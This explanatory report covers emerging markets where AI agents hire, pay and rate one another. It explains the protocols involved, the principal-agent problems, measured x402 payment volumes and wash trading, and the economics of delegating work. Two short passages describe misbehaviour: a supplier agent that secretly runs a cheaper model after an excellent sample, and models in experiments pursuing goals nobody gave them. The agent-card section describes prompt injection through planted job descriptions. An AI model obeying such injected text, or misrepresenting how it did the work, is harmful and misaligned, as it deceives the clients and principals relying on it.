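# Markets in which AI agents hire one another: economic and security risks

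## What does it mean for AI agents to trade work with one another?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and search through documents. Since 2025, software companies have published open standards that let one agent find another on the internet, give it a job and pay for the result, sometimes without a person approving the deal. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the term "AI labour market" for a system in which agents negotiate, contract for and carry out work among themselves.

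An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When one agent hires another and pays for the work, the first is the client agent and the second is the supplier agent. An agent can hold both roles. A supplier that hires another agent to do part of its job also becomes a client, and the successive hirings form a delegation chain.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a possible future in which one robot pays another to do a task that is nearer to the second robot, and the second pays an online agent for information about whether the price is fair. The paper uses the term "permeability" for how much events in such a market and the wider economy can affect each other. Permeability is high when agents spend their principals' dollars, and would be almost zero in a laboratory market that ran on play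 money.

### Sub-agents, data services and hired agents

Much of what people call multi-agent AI involves a single owner. A company's orchestrating agent splits a job among sub-agents that the same company runs, then assembles the results. The agents don't pay one another, and the company can inspect or replace any part of the system. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that even these teams can have conflicts of interest, because each sub-agent holds information that its supervisor lacks and because language models in experiments have pursued goals that nobody gave them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, are more reserved. They write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that the situation changes once agents act for different people with objectives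 unknown to one another. In a market, interests conflict however often models scheme, because the company behind a supplier agent earns more if it spends less on the job.

Delegation, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero define it, involves dividing a task into parts and also passing on authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. An agent that looks up an exchange rate from a paid data service is doing something simpler. It asks a fixed question and gets a fixed kind of answer, and the service doesn't choose how to reach a goal.

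This report covers the remaining arrangement, in which an agent hires another agent that answers to someone else. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from buying a data service. A server that sells "company reports" may retrieve them from a database or have an agent write each one on request, and the buyer's payment looks the same either way.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a small firm that makes garden pumps wants to sell them in Poland. Its 40-page product manual is in English, and nobody on the staff reads Polish. The office manager tells the firm's agent to have the manual translated and checked by Friday for no more than $60, and then turns to other things.

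The firm's agent has its own language model, so it could attempt the translation itself. In the delegation paper, Tomašev and colleagues list three alternatives. The agent could pass the job to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, hire an outside agent it already trusts, or hire a stranger. Each option carries different transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing terms, checking the work and enforcing the deal. Suppose the firm's agent has never bought a translation before and looks for two strangers, one to translate and one to check the work.

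The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) helps agents find suppliers, a step called discovery. Google released it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, has housed it since August 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol standardises four things: the agent card, in which an agent's provider describes it; the task, which is the unit of work; the message; and the artifact, which is the task's output. The A2A project describes three ways for a client to find a card: fetching it from a fixed address on the supplier's website, searching a curated registry, or using details that a programmer has entered by hand. A client that does not yet know whose website to visit needs a registry or a marketplace. The pump firm's agent searches a marketplace, a service that lists agents, matches jobs to them and may also handle payment, ratings and disputes.

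Next, the client reads each provider's agent card, a machine-readable file that sets out who runs the agent, what it can do and how to reach it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that the current version has 14 fields, 8 of them compulsory. The most detailed field lists the jobs on offer, with free-text descriptions and sample requests. The client's language model reads this text directly when it chooses a provider, so an attacker could plant text there that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. A provider can sign its card cryptographically, which helps a client confirm who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but the signature does not show whether the agent can do the jobs listed.

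None of the 14 fields holds a price. The two agents can agree on a price by exchanging messages, or the marketplace can run an auction. In AI-Work, Chiu and colleagues' simulated market, suppliers bid against a posted budget and the platform scores each bid on price and reputation together. The pump firm's agent agrees to pay $30 for the translation and $10 for the check.

The firm's agent now has to hand over files and permissions. To get the manual, it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. The firm's document store runs an MCP server. The agent's software can list what the server offers, then call a tool by name with the necessary details, such as "read file" and the file's title. Since the July 2026 version, every such request carries all the information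 the server needs to process it, with no opening handshake (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP connects an agent to its tools. Work passes between agents through A2A, so the firm's agent sends the manual to the translation agent in an A2A message, as an attached file or a link. A link that opens only the manual is safer than one that opens the whole folder, which would also expose the firm's invoices.

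What happens next is invisible to the client by design. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, and the firm's agent sees neither its model nor its tools nor its plan. The translation agent may well be using a skill, an installable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. The Agent Skills format is a folder with one compulsory file of instructions and, if the author wishes, scripts and reference material. The agent keeps only the name and description of each skill at hand and reads the full instructions when a job calls for them. (Confusingly, the list of jobs on an agent card also goes by the name "skills".)

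During the work, the client can see whether the task is submitted, working, or waiting for input, perhaps because the supplier has asked whether to convert inches to millimetres. On delivery, the supplier attaches the Polish manual as an artifact and marks the task completed. This status is the supplier's own report that the work is done. Ghumare counts nine task states in the protocol, and none records that the client has accepted the work.

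The client therefore has to decide whether to accept the work. The firm's agent sends both versions to the checking agent, which finds that a pressure limit of 6 bar on page 31 has become 60 bar. The firm's agent cannot reopen the job, because A2A returns an error when a client sends a message to a completed task. It must start a new task to request a correction, and whether the correction is free depends on what the two sides agreed or on the marketplace's rules. Here the supplier fixes the number, and the firm's agent accepts the work.

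Agents can pay one another through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online resource with a small transfer when requesting it. According to documentation from Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that started x402, the supplier's server first answers a request with a price. The client signs a payment and resends the request with the signature attached, and an intermediary called the facilitator verifies the payment. The server then does the work, asks the facilitator to settle the payment and returns the result. The money is most often USDC, a stablecoin, or digital token designed to hold the value of a dollar. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new body with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, would govern the protocol and support cards as well. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402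 as one of at least two competing standards.

If the agents follow that sequence exactly, the client pays before seeing the result. This hardly matters for a data lookup that costs a cent. For a $30 translation, the client would do better with escrow, which the pump firm's marketplace offers. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the client accepts the work.

Finally, the firm's agent can leave a rating with the marketplace, or on a public blockchain under a proposed standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025). The standard has one registry that gives each agent a lasting identity number and another for feedback from its clients. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis designed these registries because, they argued, A2A assumed that the two sides already trusted each other. Other services can combine this feedback into a reputation score, a public number that summarises an agent's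 past work.

### What the client cannot see

The pump firm wants an accurate manual for little money, and the company behind the translation agent wants the fee for little work. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates a task to another whose interests differ and whose knowledge or conduct it cannot fully observe. In economics, an "agent" is anyone, human or machine, who acts for someone else. The problem occurs twice in the pump firm's job, between the office manager and the firm's agent and between that agent and each supplier. Rauba and colleagues use the standard term "agency loss" for the gap between what the delegating party intended and what it gets.

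One problem, adverse selection, arises before hiring because the client cannot see quality in advance and suppliers can misdescribe themselves. The textbook case is the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell sound cars from bad ones will pay only for the average, so owners of sound cars stop selling. The same can happen with translated manuals. Suppose a careful translation is worth $40 to the pump firm and a careless one is worth nothing, because someone must redo it. If half the suppliers are careless and all the cards read alike, the firm should offer at most $20. A careful supplier with costs of $25 then drops out, leaving the careless ones, even though a deal at $30 would have benefited both sides.

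Chiu and colleagues centre their simulation on this gap. Every supplier has a true skill level that no participant can observe directly, and a public reputation that tracks it imperfectly. Instead of relying on reputation, a client could ask for a sample page, which economists call screening, or a good supplier could offer a refund guarantee that a bad one could not afford. The sample page has a weakness peculiar to this trade, because a supplier can run an excellent model on the sample and a cheap one on the other 39 pages.

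That trick is an example of moral hazard, in which one party cannot see how the other behaves after the deal is made. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner digs. On a flat wage the miner shirks, the chance of a rich find is one in three, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for a rich find, makes it worthwhile for the miner to work hard, which doubles the chance of a rich find and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. The translation agent's flat $30 fee creates the same incentive to shirk, since its operator keeps whatever it does not spend on computing. Paying by the token (the fragments of text by which model providers bill) does not solve the problem. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that it rewards padding, and that a supplier can still save money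 by secretly using a weaker model.

Their own answer is to pay for quality, and they work out what a client can achieve that way if it can judge the finished work but cannot see which model the supplier used or how many tokens it spent. With a given model, spending x tokens yields quality

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the best that model can do and k sets how quickly it gets there, so that early tokens help a lot and later ones hardly at all. The client pays a share α of the work's value. The supplier keeps αq − cx, with c the model's cost per token. Unless α exceeds c/(Mk), running the model does not pay. Above that threshold a bigger share buys more tokens. If the stronger model also has the higher threshold, there may be a larger share at which the supplier's best choice jumps from the cheap model to the strong one.

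In an invented example, the cheap model has a ceiling of 70 out of 100 and a threshold of 0.05, while the strong model has a ceiling of 90 and a threshold of 0.10. The supplier switches to the strong model only when the client offers about 68% of the value. At that price, the client gets work of quality 77 and keeps roughly 25 points of value after paying. If the client offers 22%, it gets work of quality 54 from the cheap model but keeps 42 points, so it does better by accepting mediocre work.

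Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairs of openly downloadable models, using mathematics problems and multi-subject exam questions. When simple learning algorithms played both client and supplier, the two sides settled on terms close to those predicted. These results may be a less reliable guide to translation, because they assume that value rises in proportion to accuracy, whereas one wrong pressure limit can ruin forty pages of otherwise good translation.

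 The model also takes for granted that the client can measure quality, and nobody at the pump firm reads Polish.

The firm therefore pays for verification, which means checking the delivered work directly, by tests, repetition or proof, instead of relying on reputation. But the checking agent is also a hired stranger, and it earns the same $10 whether it compares the manuals line by line or glances at them and reports no errors.

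Clients can also misbehave. In *Diagon* (2026), a test market, agents may not do their own tasks, so they must hire one another. The client reviews the delivered work and then chooses to pay between half and all of the agreed bid. A client can therefore underpay for good work by claiming to find faults in it.

### How agents differ from human freelancers

Freelance platforms such as Upwork have dealt with all of this for years, and AI-Work borrows its design from them, but its workers are different. A human translator who does good work soon has no time for new customers. The operator of a translation agent can start more copies, so the same agent can serve the pump firm and hundreds of other customers at once, up to the limits of its computing budget. The agent can also add a speciality by installing a skill, whereas a person might need months of study.

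An agent also doesn't need a minimum wage. Its operator has to cover the cost of computing, and competition can push the price of a translation down towards that cost, far below what a person could live on.

For trust, the most important difference between AI agents and human freelancers is identity. A freelancer who cheats a customer can open a new account, but a platform can make this harder by asking for a passport, since a person usually has only one. A new agent needs little more than a web domain, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note is cheap. An operator can just as easily keep a well-rated agent's name and replace the model behind it overnight, without changing the agent card that clients see.

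When identities are easy to create, one party can also run many accounts that look independent, known as Sybil identities. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that these can inflate the reputation of fake agents in its registry. A dishonest translation company could invent twenty satisfied customers this way. It could also offer the pump firm a translation agent under one name and a checking agent under another, and collect both fees.

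## How much of this trade exists today?

The best public evidence comes from x402, because most of its payments settle on blockchains that anyone can inspect. When Coinbase opened a marketplace for x402 services in April 2026, it reported 165 million payments, about 69,000 active agents and $50 million in volume, according to the bitcoin news site TFTC. Other counts are much lower. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compared three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million in a press report, about $3 million in blockchain records, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to fake activity. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in this industry and has little reason to understate the volume.

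The most detailed count covers Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 136.7 million payments there in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. At most $20.3 million of that was trade between independent parties. The researchers could trace only $187,861 from apparently unconnected payers to publicly listed services.

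### How to recognise a payment, and who made it

When a client signs an x402 payment, the facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The program that tracks USDC balances then records the use of a signed authorisation. This record doesn't show whether the payment used x402, because the client and server exchange the request and price over the ordinary web, and other software uses the same kind of authorisation. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, found that 90% of the money moved with these authorisations was on a blockchain called Arbitrum, where a program for moving USDC between blockchains received nearly all of it in August.

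Ling and colleagues therefore counted a payment only if it left an authorisation record and came through one of 30 known facilitators. Counting every authorisation on Base would have raised the total to $772 million, and counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted an authorisation would have raised it to $42 billion.

The blockchain also records the payer's and the payee's addresses, but not who controls them. Anyone can create any number of addresses for free. If the company behind the translation agent paid itself $30 from a second wallet, the entry would look just like a payment from the pump firm. Investigators of other markets detect fake trading by looking for round-the-clock activity, identical amounts and groups of wallets funded from one source. These signs are less useful here because legitimate agents also run through the night, pay the same fixed price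 for every call and often draw on one company account.

An honest payment moves money to somebody else, so Ling and colleagues grouped wallets into clusters and checked whether the money left the payer's own cluster. They put two wallets in the same cluster if the wallets' money came from the same dedicated funder, meaning one that funds hardly anyone outside the group, or if their addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. A shared exchange such as Binance does not count as a link because it funds many unrelated people.

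A payment counted as fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if the payment took place within a cluster of linked wallets that no money ever left. It counted as internal if the payer and payee belonged to the same cluster and some money had left that cluster. All other payments were unattributed, because the payee was outside the payer's cluster or the payer had no known cluster.

| Ling and colleagues' groups | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
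|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal to a linked cluster | 87.2 million | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

Three wallets made more than 90% of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster belongs to a service called lnpay, where 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub. The hub received $415,765 and returned 98.3% of it to the wallet that had funded the others.

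Internal payments are not necessarily fake. A company that holds its customers' money might fund all their agents from one account and record real purchases within its own system. Ling and colleagues accept this, but argue that such entries are like a payment processor's internal bookkeeping, which nobody would count as new merchants signing up. To test how much their result depends on shared funding as evidence, they set aside every cluster that had no other sign of a link. Fictitious and internal payments together then fell from 85% of the total to 72%.

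A handful of operators account for most of the activity, however one interprets these clusters. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal shares to nearly 1 when one party has almost everything, was above 0.98 for payers, recipients and value. The 112 busiest paying wallets made half of all payments, but grouping wallets into clusters reduces that number to three operators. Coinbase's facilitator handled 64% of payments. On a map of who paid whom, most of the traffic forms separate stars, each with many wallets paying one hub, and the 20 largest stars carry 93% of the traffic.

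### Why the estimate is so wide

The $20.3 million ceiling is the total that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious, so it includes every internal payment as possible trade. Excluding those payments leaves $12.8 million. The $187,861 is the part of that $12.8 million that went to sellers listed in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. Those sellers received $13.3 million in total, but nearly 99% of it came from wallets linked to the recipient.

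Most of the uncertainty therefore concerns about $12.6 million that went to unidentified wallets. Some of these wallets may belong to private services that never joined the catalogue. Others may be personal wallets, or second wallets of the payer that the clustering missed. Payments between unrelated parties may not be for services either. The surge of October 2025, for example, coincided with the launch of PING, a crypto token that people could create by paying through x402. The true total could also be below the lower figure, because a seller can buy from itself through a wallet with no visible link to it.

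Ling and colleagues also classified wallets by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample as organic or not, and models trained on those labels classified 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This is weak evidence, as the researchers warn, because real agents and scripts behave alike and the labellers may have labelled anything that looked automatic as not organic.

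Better evidence would have to come from outside the blockchain. Companies that hold wallets for customers could disclose which wallets belong to different customers, and sellers outside the catalogue could publish their payment addresses. Servers could issue signed receipts for what they deliver, but a receipt proves little if the seller is also the buyer, so someone independent would have to confirm who the customer was.

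### Why the number of payments is easy to inflate

Because the facilitator usually pays the network fee, an operator who sends money in a circle gets nearly all of it back and can send it again. The lnpay cluster's 31.6 million payments cost its funder less than $7,000. Operators can benefit from the higher payment counts, because a public index called x402scan ranks services by number of payments and some crypto projects use such counts to promote their tokens.

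Ling and colleagues estimated that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in network fees (about a quarter of a cent per payment), which the facilitators would pay. They based that estimate on 39 sampled transactions. A larger sample, spread across months and facilitators, gave an estimate of $142,996.

Coinbase began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, and the daily number of payments dropped by about 684,000, the largest lasting fall in the period. Some of the large fleets of wallets were closing down in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain the whole drop. The earlier boom came from more payments per wallet rather than from new users. Between October and December 2025, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average wallet's payments rose from 23 a month to 920.

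Newer counts need the same caution. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, in data collected on 3 August. The daily rate was more than twice that of January to June. But the payments totaled only $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each, and the researchers don't describe any step to remove self-payments. In October, a dashboard run by the company t54 showed nearly 12 million x402 payments on another blockchain, the XRP Ledger. Adrian (2026), in *x402-Zahlungen*, pointed out that this number doesn't show how many users there are or how many dollars changed hands. On Base, t54's hub belongs to a cluster that made 29.5 million payments, of which 0.9% went to anyone outside the cluster.

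There is some evidence of real growth. Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) reported in August that payment volume, excluding wash trades, had passed its previous peak, with most of the increase on Polygon, a blockchain that Ling and colleagues did not study. A September count by the analytics firm TRM Labs covers Polygon, Base and Solana. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, put the total at $52.7 million over 198.9 million payments, but judged that agents did not generate most of the volume and that much of it wasn't commerce.

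### What agents buy

Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but these led to 811 payment addresses because two sellers had produced 77% of the listings from templates. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. The median lifetime income among the 624 was $3.96. When the researchers sent one simple request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 replied with a request for payment.

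Agents that offer themselves for hire are hard to find. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues scanned 36.1 million web domains and found 310 public agent cards. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities in the ERC-8004 registries, but registering an identity doesn't mean that an agent has work or can do any.

Most x402 payments buy data or a call to a piece of software. Levine's examples are a web-scraping service that charges a cent per query, rented browser sessions and image generation. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that over 87% of x402 payments on Base were for ten cents or less. wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* adds that agents also buy computing power and the output of other AI models. An agent could be producing some of what these services sell. But at a few cents per request,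 the buyer is getting a standard product, and hardly anyone is commissioning a job like the pump firm's $30 translation.

The payment map also shows little sign of delegation chains. A supplier that hired another agent would receive a fee and pay part of it onwards, but Ling and colleagues found that very few wallets both receive and make payments. A supplier could still hide a chain by receiving fees in one wallet and paying from another.

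Much of the genuine demand also seems to depend on when people are active. Wallets that regularly paid services in the catalogue and had no known link to an operator made many more payments at certain hours of the day. Wallets in the fictitious group paid at almost the same rate day and night.

### Marketplaces for hiring agents

Several companies are trying to build a market for larger jobs. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened OKX AI on 30 June 2026. A representative described it as "Upwork for Agents" in The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Fifty service providers had taken part in a closed trial, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*.

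OKX AI has one part where developers list their agents with services and prices, and another where a client agent posts a task, looks for a supplier and pays on delivery. The client pays instantly for each call to a standard service, such as a price lookup, while the plan for complex work is to hold the money in escrow. Each agent has one identity and builds its reputation from both kinds of work, so a translation agent could earn ratings on small jobs before anyone trusted it with a 40-page manual. According to the rules of a contest on the developer site HackQuest, an agent must pass OKX's internal review before it goes live.

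Escrow and a way to settle disputes matter most for hiring, but OKX marked both as "coming soon" when it introduced its payment protocol in *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*. Sandmark's report on the marketplace, *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, described them the same way and found that early use consisted of cheap, repeated calls for market data and risk checks. At that stage, OKX AI worked much like the data services already on x402.

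OKX doesn't appear to have published how many jobs agents have completed on its market or how much they have earned. One team in the HackQuest contest listed its agent under the number 4187. If OKX numbers agents in order, a few thousand had registered by then. The team also built tools for watching escrow payments and ranking open jobs, which suggests that the hiring side had begun to work.

OKX announced in *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce* that it is also writing a common standard for such jobs with the Ethereum Foundation and Virtuals, a crypto platform for AI agents. The standard fills the gap in A2A, where a task ends when the supplier reports that it has finished. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a job starts as "open" and becomes "funded" when the client puts the money in escrow. It becomes "submitted" when the supplier delivers the work. An evaluator then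 marks it "completed", which releases the payment, or "rejected", which refunds the client. If the deadline passes first, the job becomes "expired" and the client can get the money back.

The standard lets the client act as evaluator, so a dishonest client could reject a good translation, take back the $30 and keep the Polish text. An evaluator who did nothing until the deadline would also leave the supplier unpaid. In Chainlink's *Agent Labor*, a prototype from a programming contest, several language models act as evaluators and must agree on the quality of the work before the supplier gets any money.

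Virtuals is the only company in this group with a sizeable payment record. In Ling and colleagues' data, its facilitator handled 2.0 million x402 payments worth $4.3 million. The average payment was $2.18, well above the 32-cent average for x402 on Base as a whole and closer to what a small job might cost. But these figures cover payments of every kind, and the researchers don't report how many payments were for jobs or how many stayed within one cluster.

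### Trade outside the public record

Agents' card payments don't appear on a blockchain. The sellers in Levine's examples all accept cards, and Circle, which issues USDC, told Chainalysis that card networks serve the agent purchases that consumers initiate. Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402, also supports cards. According to the data company Dune, the protocol lets an agent approve a spending limit once and then make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that the protocol settled about $25,000 across 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, from mid-March 2026.

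Trade under ordinary business contracts is even harder to observe. The pump firm could take out a yearly subscription to a translation company's agent and pay by invoice, and its own agent could then send manuals all year with no separate payments. A large software platform could let its customers' agents hire outside developers' agents, record the jobs in its own database and pay the developers monthly. This trade could already exceed everything on x402 or be close to nothing, and only the companies involved have the records.

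## Does hiring another agent make work cheaper?

Firms faced this question long before AI agents existed. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy almost any service in a market. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), he answered that a firm forms where organising work internally costs less than arranging it through the market. By the same logic, a firm should buy from outside when the price plus transaction costs is less than the cost of doing the work itself.

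Oliver Williamson, another economist, named three features of a transaction that affect whether a firm buys work or does it itself. The first is how often the transaction recurs, since vetting a supplier costs about the same for one manual as for fifty. The second is uncertainty, or how hard it is to specify and monitor the terms. The third is asset specificity, or how much one side must invest in something useful only for this deal. If the pump firm pays for a glossary that works with only one supplier's agent, it can't easily leave when that supplier raises its price. The theory therefore predicts that firms will do highly specific work themselves and buy generic work.

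### A rule for one job

For the pump firm's agent, hiring a known supplier or a stranger beats using its own model or sub-agent if

price + search + checking + (chance of an undetected fault × loss from the fault) < cost of doing the job oneself.

Suppose competition has pushed the price of the translation down from $30 to $2. (All the numbers here are invented.) The firm's own agent would spend $6 on computing to do the same job. Finding a supplier costs $0.10 and checking the work costs $1.50, so hiring costs $3.60 in total, a saving of $2.40. But if a fault gets past the check, the firm loses $100 on a reprint. Hiring is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of an undetected fault is below 2.4%.

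The supplier charges a third of what the firm's own agent would spend, but hiring it costs more overall if more than about one in 42 of its translations (2.4%) is printed with a fault. Even if the supplier worked for free, the highest acceptable fault rate would rise only to 4.4%. If a fault cost the firm $1,000, because a wrong pressure limit had burst a customer's pump, the acceptable rate at the $2 price would drop to 0.24%.

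The quality of the check matters more than its price. Suppose one translation in ten arrives with a serious fault. If a checker catches eight out of ten faults, hiring costs $5.60 in total, just under the $6 for doing the job internally. If it catches seven out of ten, the total rises to $6.60, and with no check it is $12.10.

The rule assumes that the firm's own agent makes no undetected faults. If it made them 1% of the time, using it would cost $7, and hiring the stranger would be cheaper as long as the stranger's fault rate was below 3.4%. The rule also shows why a client might stay with a supplier that charges more. Suppose the firm has bought before from an agent that charges $3, needs no search and only a 50-cent spot check, and lets a fault through 1% of the time. Hiring that agent costs $4.50 in all, compared with $5.60 for a stranger with a 2% fault rate.

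### How big is the price gap?

Agents are already far cheaper than people on tasks that both can do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people charged $24.79 on average, while an open-source agent doing the same tasks cost $0.94 per task with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.6% less time. The researchers say this potential saving depends on the agents' work being good enough, and that people may still need to check it.

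On larger projects, quality is the main obstacle. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project was worth $632.60 and took a person 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. When the index launched in 2025, human evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, about twice the runner-up's score.

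*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduced the test, also defines a measure of savings called autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when the client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one, human or AI. With a 16.1% success rate, the saving could be at most about 16% if the successful projects were of average value. If they were all worth $200, the median project value, the saving would be about 5%.

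Autoflation leaves out the cost of finding out which projects the agent got right. A client that tries an agent first, and hires a person if the work fails, saves money only if running the agent and checking its work cost less than the success rate times the human price. That limit is about $102 for a $632.60 project and $32 for a $200 project. At the average rate, $32 buys less than an hour and a half of a person's time. The limit will rise as agents improve, but Scale Labs considers current automated systems unable to judge these projects, so for now a person has to check the work.

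All of these figures compare agents with people. An agent's alternative to hiring another agent is usually to do the work itself, and the cost gap is then much smaller. In the 2025 comparison, the two versions of the agent differed by $1.45 per task, which would buy about four minutes of a freelancer's time. That amount would have to cover the cost of finding a supplier and checking its work, as well as the supplier's profit. The client could also rent the cheaper model directly and run it as a sub-agent.

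A supplier is worth hiring only if it has something the client cannot simply rent, such as specialised tools, private data or a record of thousands of similar jobs. Some low prices, such as $2 for a translation, may also be temporary introductory offers. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, point out that an agent may rationally take badly paid work for the experience, and good reviews from early jobs help it charge more later.

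### Prices in a simulated market

The live marketplaces have published too little to show how prices move when agents bid against each other, but AI-Work, the simulation by Chiu and colleagues, gives some idea. In each of its 100 rounds, a supplier agent either bids or trains. A bid lists up to five jobs in order of preference, with a price for each. A supplier that trains earns nothing in that round but closes a tenth of the gap between its current skill and a perfect score.

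For each job, the platform ranks the bidders by

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4,

with a little random noise. Reputation runs from 0 to 1. It is a running average in which older results count for less. The formula lets a low price make up for a weak record: a supplier with a reputation of 0.6 outranks one with 0.8 that asks for the full budget if it bids below about 65% of the budget. Each job then goes to its top-ranked bidder. A supplier can take three jobs per round, so if it gets more offers it keeps the ones it prefers and the others pass to the next bidder in line.

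Chiu and colleagues tested eight language models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, by undercutting the others. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the posted budget, the lowest of any model, and it won 93% of the time.

Chiu and colleagues tested what happens when the platform reveals the previous round's winning prices. They used ten versions of the market with different rules for ranking, reputation, training and matching, and prices fell in all ten. Across all versions, winning bids in the last ten rounds averaged 0.61 of the posted budget, compared with 0.71 when prices stayed secret. The agents did not communicate with each other. They bid lower after seeing what had won, much as people do on freelance platforms, where earlier research found that open auctions depress wages.

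Lower prices could also give suppliers less reason to invest in skill, though the evidence for this is weaker. Training in the last ten rounds fell from 19.7% to 18.0% of the agents' choices on average, but it fell in only five of the ten versions. Over the full 100 rounds, it hardly changed.

Another experiment replaced the flat fee with pay in proportion to the quality of the work. Client utility, the simulation's measure of how much clients benefit, rose in all ten versions, from 0.31 to 0.66 on average. Chiu and colleagues attribute this partly to extra training, but their results suggest that training played a small part. Training increased late in the run in only four versions. In one of the others, agents trained less over the whole run than under the flat fee, yet client utility still rose from 0.30 to 0.67. The gain probably came mostly from clients paying less for poor work, or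 from agents bidding on jobs they could do well.

These experiments show whether a rule raises or lowers prices, but the size of the effect is specific to the simulation. In the main experiments, the software generates the quality of each job from the supplier's hidden skill, so no agent translates or programs anything. There are no disputes, and suppliers pay nothing for computing, so prices have no natural floor. Clients also learn the quality of finished work without paying to check it, whereas in the pump firm's case the cost of checking can cancel the saving.

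### Would cheaper deals shrink firms?

If agents cut the cost of using markets, Coase's reasoning implies that firms should buy more and do less themselves. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes this case, arguing that agents could do most of the work behind transaction costs for very little money. An agent can ask for dozens of quotes at once and keep haggling long after a person would have given up, because its time costs almost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy once agents do this well.

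*Going Headless?* (2026) applies the argument to companies that sell AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers used to buy these products as complete packages because connecting parts from separate suppliers cost more than the premium the seller charged. If an agent can connect the parts, customers will pay only for those that remain hard to assemble. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, go furthest, suggesting that a firm may shrink to one director and many agents.

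Hiring another agent may not make work cheaper. Easy communication can make a market more expensive to use. Shahidi and colleagues warn that employers receive so many AI-written applications that it becomes harder to find the right candidate, and a marketplace where bidding is free could similarly overwhelm the pump firm's agent with bids. They also recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search so easy, but this largely did not happen.

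Agents may also reduce the cost of running a firm. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that firms are limited in size largely because people communicate slowly and need supervision. Agents that belong to one owner can share information almost instantly, and their designers can try to train out any tendency to shirk, so a firm made up of such agents might grow larger. Whether firms shrink or grow depends on whether costs fall further inside the firm or in the market. Economists have theories about this but hardly any measurements so far.

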